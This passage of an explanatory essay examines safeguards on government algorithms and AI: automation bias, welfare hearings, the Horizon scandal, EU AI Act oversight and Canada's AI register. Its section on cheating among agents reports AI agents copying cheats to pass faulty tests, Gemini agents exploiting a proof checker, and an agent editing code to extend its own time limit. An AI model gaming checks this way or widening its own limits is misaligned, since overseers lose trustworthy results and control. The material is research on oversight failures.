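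These results are compatible, because the simulator studies compared people with an aid to people without one, while the Dutch experiments compared the same advice from two sources. People may rely too much on advice in general, without giving a computer special authority. If so, AI adds to the problem mainly by supplying advice on every file, where officials used to consult an expert on only a few. People also don't always defer to advice. Judges often depart from risk scores, and the Colorado adjudicators edited most of the AI's drafts.

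Agencies often defend their tools by citing staff's independent judgement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined ten documents about controversial American risk assessments and found that all ten emphasised human discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for instance, said its child-welfare screening tool would have few if any unintended harmful effects because staff were willing to use their own judgement. The strength of that defence depends on the conditions in which staff make their judgements.

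One such condition is when reviewers see the algorithm's recommendation. In *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a 2026 simulation of decisions about welfare eligibility, reviewers either assessed the case provisionally before seeing the recommendation or saw the recommendation first. Across 16,070 decisions, showing the recommendation first lowered the share of errors corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the reviewer.

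A more accurate algorithm also made reviewers depend on it more in unusual cases, but only when they saw its advice first. This could hurt people with missing documents or irregular income from gig work, whose cases are the least typical.

However, the reviewers were four language models, so the result only suggests how people might behave. A model doesn't get tired or worry about its career, and it may give too much weight to whatever text comes first. The researchers offer their findings as hypotheses for human experiments. An agency could run one cheaply by randomly splitting staff into two groups, giving both the same old files with some errors planted in the recommendations, and showing each group the recommendations at a different point. The simulation applies more directly to an agency that uses language models as reviewers.

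### Cheating among AI agents

In some pipelines, one AI agent already passes its work to the next with no person in between. Anthropic expects some institutions to consist entirely of agents where agents are faster or cheaper than people.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when such agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. These results all come from the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

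| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat assessed by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy the method. This is like an office refusing a fraudulent claim but leaving it on file where other claimants can see how it was done.

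Cheating also rose sharply when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only four of 68 agents with an empty record cheated, while 30 of 68 lone agents did with it. The added sentence didn't ask for cheating, which was still banned, but it indicated to the agents what the system would reward.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned others early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet marked as accepted, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but ended at 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

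Whether agents copy a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, all the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

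A Google DeepMind case study shows that cheating can start among AI agents without anyone planting it. tbreak reports that 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a hole in the program that checked their proofs. Fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes through a shared library. Other agents audited the fakes, complained and refused to take part. But Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop the spread, so accurate complaints couldn't correct the procedure.

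### New effects and larger ones

Most of these effects are older than AI. Bartling and Fischbacher open their paper with Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others. Managers have long set targets without asking how staff would meet them. People also follow bad advice from human experts and copy colleagues who get away with breaking a rule. AI mainly changes how often these things happen and how far they reach.

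A greater volume of decisions can still make human review nominal. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that producing another decision with AI costs very little, while reviewing a disputed decision still takes a person's time. Reviewers therefore have less time for each case unless the agency hires more of them, even if nobody has changed the rules or told them to be less careful.

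The loss of people who might refuse is closer to a new kind of effect. Suppose a dishonest instruction must pass through three people, each of whom obeys 42 per cent of the time, as in the die-roll experiment. If they decide independently, all three will obey about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for three machine agents that each obey 93 per cent of the time. Real colleagues influence one another, so 7 per cent is probably too low for many offices, but organisations have always relied on the chance that somebody in the chain would object.

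Copies of one model are also likely to make the same choice, so adding more of them may not add independent judgement. When they could see an accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. An agency that uses the same model at every step could get objections throughout the pipeline or hardly any, depending on the model. Human staff can share a culture, but an employer can't replace them all overnight with identical workers whose obedience it has already tested.

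Employers may not choose the more honest model, either. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

Delegating to a machine may at least leave more evidence than delegating to a person, because a written prompt can stay on file, while a manager can hint at cheating aloud and leave no trace. The prompt helps an investigator if the manager used it to ask for a false report, but much less if the manager only asked for higher profits.

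## Which safeguards changed outcomes

A stored prompt can help an investigator after the harm is done. Other safeguards are meant to stop a wrong decision or reverse it before it does harm. The law requires many of these, but that shows only that lawmakers expected them to work. A count of the wrong decisions each safeguard stopped or reversed would be better evidence, but few agencies have kept one.

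### A hearing before benefits stop

In the late 1960s New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. A recipient could talk to a caseworker and object in writing, but couldn't appear before the official who made the final decision or question the people whose word the city relied on. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that this was unconstitutional. Before payments stopped, a recipient had to get:

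- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to speak and present evidence in person;
- a chance to question opposing witnesses;
- permission to bring a lawyer, though not one paid for by the state;
- a decision by someone impartial.

The hearing could be informal, and seven days' notice was usually enough. The most important requirement was that the hearing take place before aid was cut off. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) explains the Court's fear that cutting off aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

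Continuing payments until the hearing also costs the state money. Suppose 100 people appeal, each receives $600 a month, hearings take two months and 43 people win. The state pays $68,400 to the 57 ineligible people, unless it can recover the money later. The 43 eligible people receive $51,600 that they would otherwise have gone without while they waited. If a dollar mattered equally to both sides, the state would do better to stop payments before the hearing. The Court answered that a poor family can lose its home after two months without income, while an overpayment does the state no comparable harm.

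Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court set out a general test. Judges must weigh what the person could lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much an extra step would reduce it, and what that step would cost the government. The Court then allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because it thought errors were much less likely than in welfare cases. Five years after that, the Social Security Administration began the reviews in which appeals reversed about 41 per cent of termination notices. Parkin argues that courts should redo the weighing when the facts change, but found almost no cases in which anyone asked them to.

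### Who uses the hearing

Federal law had required states to offer a hearing to families refused aid for dependent children since 1935, decades before *Goldberg*, but hardly anybody used it. In 1964, when about 500,000 people in New York City were on welfare, the city had 15 appeals. Hearings across New York State rose from 188 in 1964 to 4,233 in 1967, after welfare rights groups made them a campaign tactic and federally funded lawyers began to represent recipients. This increase came three years before the Court's ruling, so organised help seems to have mattered at least as much as the legal right.

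Later figures show the same unevenness. Lens's *Seeking Justice* reports that recipients appealed 21 per cent of the time in New York City, 3.5 per cent in the rest of the state and less than 1 per cent in Texas and Wisconsin. In the city, 81 per cent of those who requested a hearing got some relief, compared with 43 per cent in suburban Suffolk County.

If Suffolk's success rate held throughout the rest of the state, appeals would correct about 170 of every 1,000 adverse decisions in the city and about 15 elsewhere, under the same state law and hearing system. City caseworkers may have made more mistakes, but they are unlikely to have made eleven times as many.

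Ignorance of the right to appeal doesn't explain much of the difference. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) describes interviews with 28 people who had lost benefits for breaking work rules. Nearly all of them thought the penalty was wrong and knew they could appeal. Lens interviewed 59 recipients and found that those who didn't appeal saw the hearing as part of the same inflexible agency. Those who did appeal usually had friends, relatives, other recipients or a community group encouraging them. The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, because Lens found many of the participants through legal aid and advocacy groups.

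The legal scholar Joel Handler, whom Parkin cites, wrote that to challenge a decision successfully, a person must know that a wrong has occurred, know of a remedy, have the resources to pursue it and expect to gain more than they lose. If each condition held independently for 70 per cent of people, all four would hold for only 24 per cent. Parkin adds that the 1996 welfare law gave many recipients more to lose by requiring them to work, since they may now have to miss a shift to attend a hearing. Free lawyers also became scarcer, and *Gideon Meets Goldberg* argues that not having one can make a hearing much less accurate and fair.

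A hearing also can't correct a decision that follows a bad rule. If someone misses an interview because the bus broke down, and the rules don't allow a second interview, the official who stops the benefit has applied the rules correctly. Frequent appeals can also weaken the pressure for reform. The law professor William Simon found that in places such as New York City, instead of correcting errors themselves, caseworkers told people to take their complaints to a hearing. Hearings reversed many individual decisions, but there is much less evidence that they prevented later errors.

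### Horizon and the computer that was presumed to work

Britain removed a protection for people accused on the basis of computer records just as a faulty system came into use. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had barred such records from criminal trials unless the side using them could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made the record inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the record.

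In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. Its reasons were sensible. Most computer errors came from people entering wrong information, which the section did little to catch. A party relying on another company's records might also be unable to prove that the company's computer had worked. Drivers accused of drink-driving had even challenged a breath test because the machine's clock was wrong. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000. Courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

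The Post Office was then installing Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters owned most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. In those 700 or so cases, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so no outside prosecutor could stop a weak case.

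Suppose a customer pays in £2,000 and a fault makes Horizon record the payment twice. Horizon calculates that the till should hold £4,000 and reports £2,000 missing. The subpostmaster can count the cash but can't see the fault. Fujitsu has the detailed transaction logs and a list of known errors. To overcome the legal presumption that the computer was working properly, the subpostmaster needs evidence from those records, but to get them she may first have to convince a court that something is wrong with the system.

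At her 2010 trial, the Post Office accused Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers argued that they hadn't received enough Horizon data to test the system, but the trial went ahead. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant.

A civil lawsuit by 555 claimants finally exposed the system's faults. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained errors that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions.

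Section 69 might not have prevented these convictions. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective familiar with a shop's tills to vouch for their records, without expert evidence. A Fujitsu or Post Office employee could perhaps have done the same for Horizon. The section would at least have made the prosecution state that the system worked and give the defence somebody to question. But the defence would still have needed the list of known errors to ask the right questions.

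For that reason, disclosure may be a better remedy than restoring the old section. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and several computing and legal experts proposed that a party relying on computer evidence should first hand over records, such as those of known faults and security audits. The party would have to prove more only if those records raised doubts. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, excluding simple devices such as breath testers. The presumption was still in force when that consultation closed in April 2025.

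AI makes the presumption harder to defend, because a statistical model can work as its makers intended and still be wrong about a particular person. A court would therefore need to know how often the model is wrong in similar cases, as well as whether it was working properly.

### What people catch when they review an algorithm

Horizon cases at least went to court, where someone other than the operator could hear the dispute. Rules on government algorithms more often rely on a human reviewer inside the agency. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and papers about two kinds of risk assessment and sorted them by the role they give people.

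| Approach | Documents | Weakness that Green identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by a machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer |
| Emphasise that staff can use discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the documents defines it precisely |

The documents that call for meaningful involvement suggest that reviewers should have authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all relevant information. Green found little evidence that these conditions make people good at catching errors. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted after training. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were.

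Review can add mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations, and reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong ones but also overturn 10 per cent of the right ones.

| Wrong before review | Wrong ones missed | Right ones overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| 20 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 60 | 24 | 14 | 38 |

Under these assumptions, review helps only if the tool is wrong in more than about one case in seven. That supports Green's argument that an agency shouldn't use human review to justify a poor tool. With the worst tool, review prevents 22 errors, but 38 people still get a wrong decision.

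The calculation weights all mistakes equally, though some are often worse than others. If wrongly stopping a benefit is much worse than wrongly paying one, an agency could let reviewers restore benefits but not remove them. Reviewers are better at checking recorded facts, such as a claimant's earnings, than at judging a risk estimate from a single file. Green cites one encouraging case, in which an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the errors made by Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool.

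Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before they use it:

1. The agency rules out uses that would violate basic rights however accurate the tool was.
2. It considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement, and whether independent tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair.
3. If people will work with the algorithm, it tests whether they make better decisions with it, first using members of the public and then the staff who will do the job.
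4. It publishes the results and gets approval from the public or an elected body.
5. After adoption, it keeps checking how staff use the tool, for example by recording overrides.

This would make the agency prove that its tool works, instead of making each affected person prove that it doesn't. It would also direct attention to the leaders who chose the tool. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

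Colorado's trial of its AI drafting tool shows that the third step is practical. The approval step has less evidence to support it. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council has had to approve surveillance technology since 2018, but gives no evidence that this prevented harm. An elected body could also approve a popular but inaccurate tool.

### Article 14 and newer advice on oversight

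Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific than most of the rules in Green's survey. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary training, authority and support.

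High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and scoring people for credit. Military systems are exempt, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to targeting software like Maven. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

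Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no track record yet. It describes what overseers should be able to do but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Even if a provider supplies a stop button, a warning about automation bias and a clear display, reviewers could still approve nearly everything.

Newer reports add practical detail but little evidence on outcomes. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on American public benefits, recommends telling staff exactly how far they may depart from an algorithm. A caseworker who can change a person's care hours only within a fixed margin has much less power than one who can replace the whole assessment. The report also recommends that agencies involve benefit recipients, who may be the first to notice that a computer has attached someone else's record to their case.

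Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's most worrying point is that hearing officers often defer to an algorithm's decision on appeal, or can't reach a different one because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria. A claimant could then get every protection in *Goldberg* and still have no standard by which to show that the result is wrong. They acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which kind of oversight works best in benefits offices, but they still state that human oversight improves outcomes. They cite Green for this claim, though Green's survey reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

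Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, extend the problem to AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps themselves. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and can control its behaviour. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They also warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting mistakes.

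One of Passi and Singh's examples is The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the final result could have missed this. Passi and Singh therefore recommend limiting an agent's permissions before it starts, watching it as it works and reviewing its records afterwards. They also want organisations that deploy agents to secure the right to audit them and to give overseers enough time and authority. Their advice draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so it is better evidence of why oversight fails than of how many errors these measures would prevent in a government office.

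### Canada's register

Outsiders can't ask whether anybody has tested an agency's algorithms if they don't know which ones it uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish registers of their AI systems, and Canada's federal government released one in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian register.

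About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees rather than the public, but an internal tool can still cause harm because it can determine whose file an officer examines. According to the register, Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data. The register includes almost nothing about how officers check the flags. About a quarter of its entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the output.

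The register also has larger omissions. It lists only 42 organisations, though the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI to report. Das and colleagues also couldn't find Chinook, a tool for processing visa and permit applications that has been criticised for years. The government may have left it out or listed it under another name, but in either case an applicant who searched for "Chinook" wouldn't find it.

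Since 2019, Canada has also required federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment covers the system's likely effects on people's rights and on fairness. Yet Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public government assessment. Agencies did not necessarily break the rule in the other 291 cases, because some tools may not make or support decisions about people, and some assessments may exist without being public. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

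The study examined only what the register discloses, so it can't show whether disclosure has prevented any wrong decisions. A register could still help, because a journalist or lawyer must know that a tool exists before asking for its error rate. It would help more if each entry gave the number of decisions, overrides, appeals and reversals.

### Acting before the harm and checking what nobody contests

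Technology can make a safeguard cheaper to provide, as a dispute over frozen bank accounts in New York shows. In 1983 a debt collector's action froze the account of Cynthia McCahey, a mother of three, although it held only welfare payments that state law protected from creditors. She waited four and a half months to get the money back. A federal appeals court upheld the procedure in 1985, partly because debtors might hide their assets if they had a hearing before the freeze.

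By the early 2000s, benefits arrived by direct deposit and were labeled electronically. In a new case, a federal judge found in 2005 that checking for these labels before freezing an account would cost very little. Such a check also protects people who would never have appealed. In 2008 New York changed its law so that banks generally couldn't freeze accounts that held only protected payments. Parkin, who represented the plaintiffs in the new case, presents it as an example of technology changing what fairness requires.

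Sampling can also cover people who did not appeal. Suppose independent doctors reviewed a random 400 of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appealed in 2024, and found 80 that the insurer should have approved. The true share of refusals that should have been approved would probably be between 16 and 24 per cent. At two hours each, the reviews would take 800 hours, which is a small amount of work for a national programme.

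The reviewers would need to obtain missing facts and apply the correct rule, or they would repeat the original mistake. The sample should also include approvals, because rechecking mainly one kind of decision, as Social Security did in the 1980s, can push staff towards making the other kind.

Sampling changes outcomes only if somebody can act on the results. A caseworker may be able to reverse one debt but not stop the rule that creates thousands. As health secretary, Margaret Heckler was able to halt the disability reviews for everyone, and she did so. Some of the largest improvements came from changing the rules, as Congress did for disability benefits in 1984 and General McChrystal did for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2009.

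Naming the person who can change a rule makes it easier to ask why they didn't change it. There is little evidence that naming someone prevents mistakes by itself, and it can do harm if that person is only the last to sign.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Failure pattern | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Parole panels that had to explain departures still made them in one case in six; nobody has measured how many errors credit notices correct | Burden of disproof | Makes explanations cheap to write but harder to verify; rerunning a model can show what would change the result |
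| Appeals | Strong for those who use them: insurers reversed about 81% of appealed Medicare Advantage refusals, but patients appealed only 11.5% | Burden of disproof | Can help people write appeals, but produces more decisions to contest and may leave hearing officers without another standard |
| Checks on input data | Good: Australian officers used to obtain pay records before raising a debt, and Robodebt's false debts followed when the department dropped that step | Unchecked input | Makes comparing records cheaper, but staff must investigate false alarms |
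| Power to halt | Good when someone uses it: Heckler stopped the disability reviews, but officials reportedly ignored alerts before the Minab strike | Nominal review | Lets one person stop a whole system, but more harm can occur before they do |
| Sampling of uncontested decisions | Good for finding errors: Michigan rechecked fraud findings that people hadn't appealed and reversed 85% of those made by computer alone | Missing feedback | Makes selecting and sorting cases cheaper, but a similar model may repeat the original error |
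| Named decision-makers | Weak for prevention: a signed ministerial briefing helped investigators trace Robodebt but didn't stop it | Misplaced blame | Can log every approval, but may attach one person's name to thousands of decisions they barely saw |
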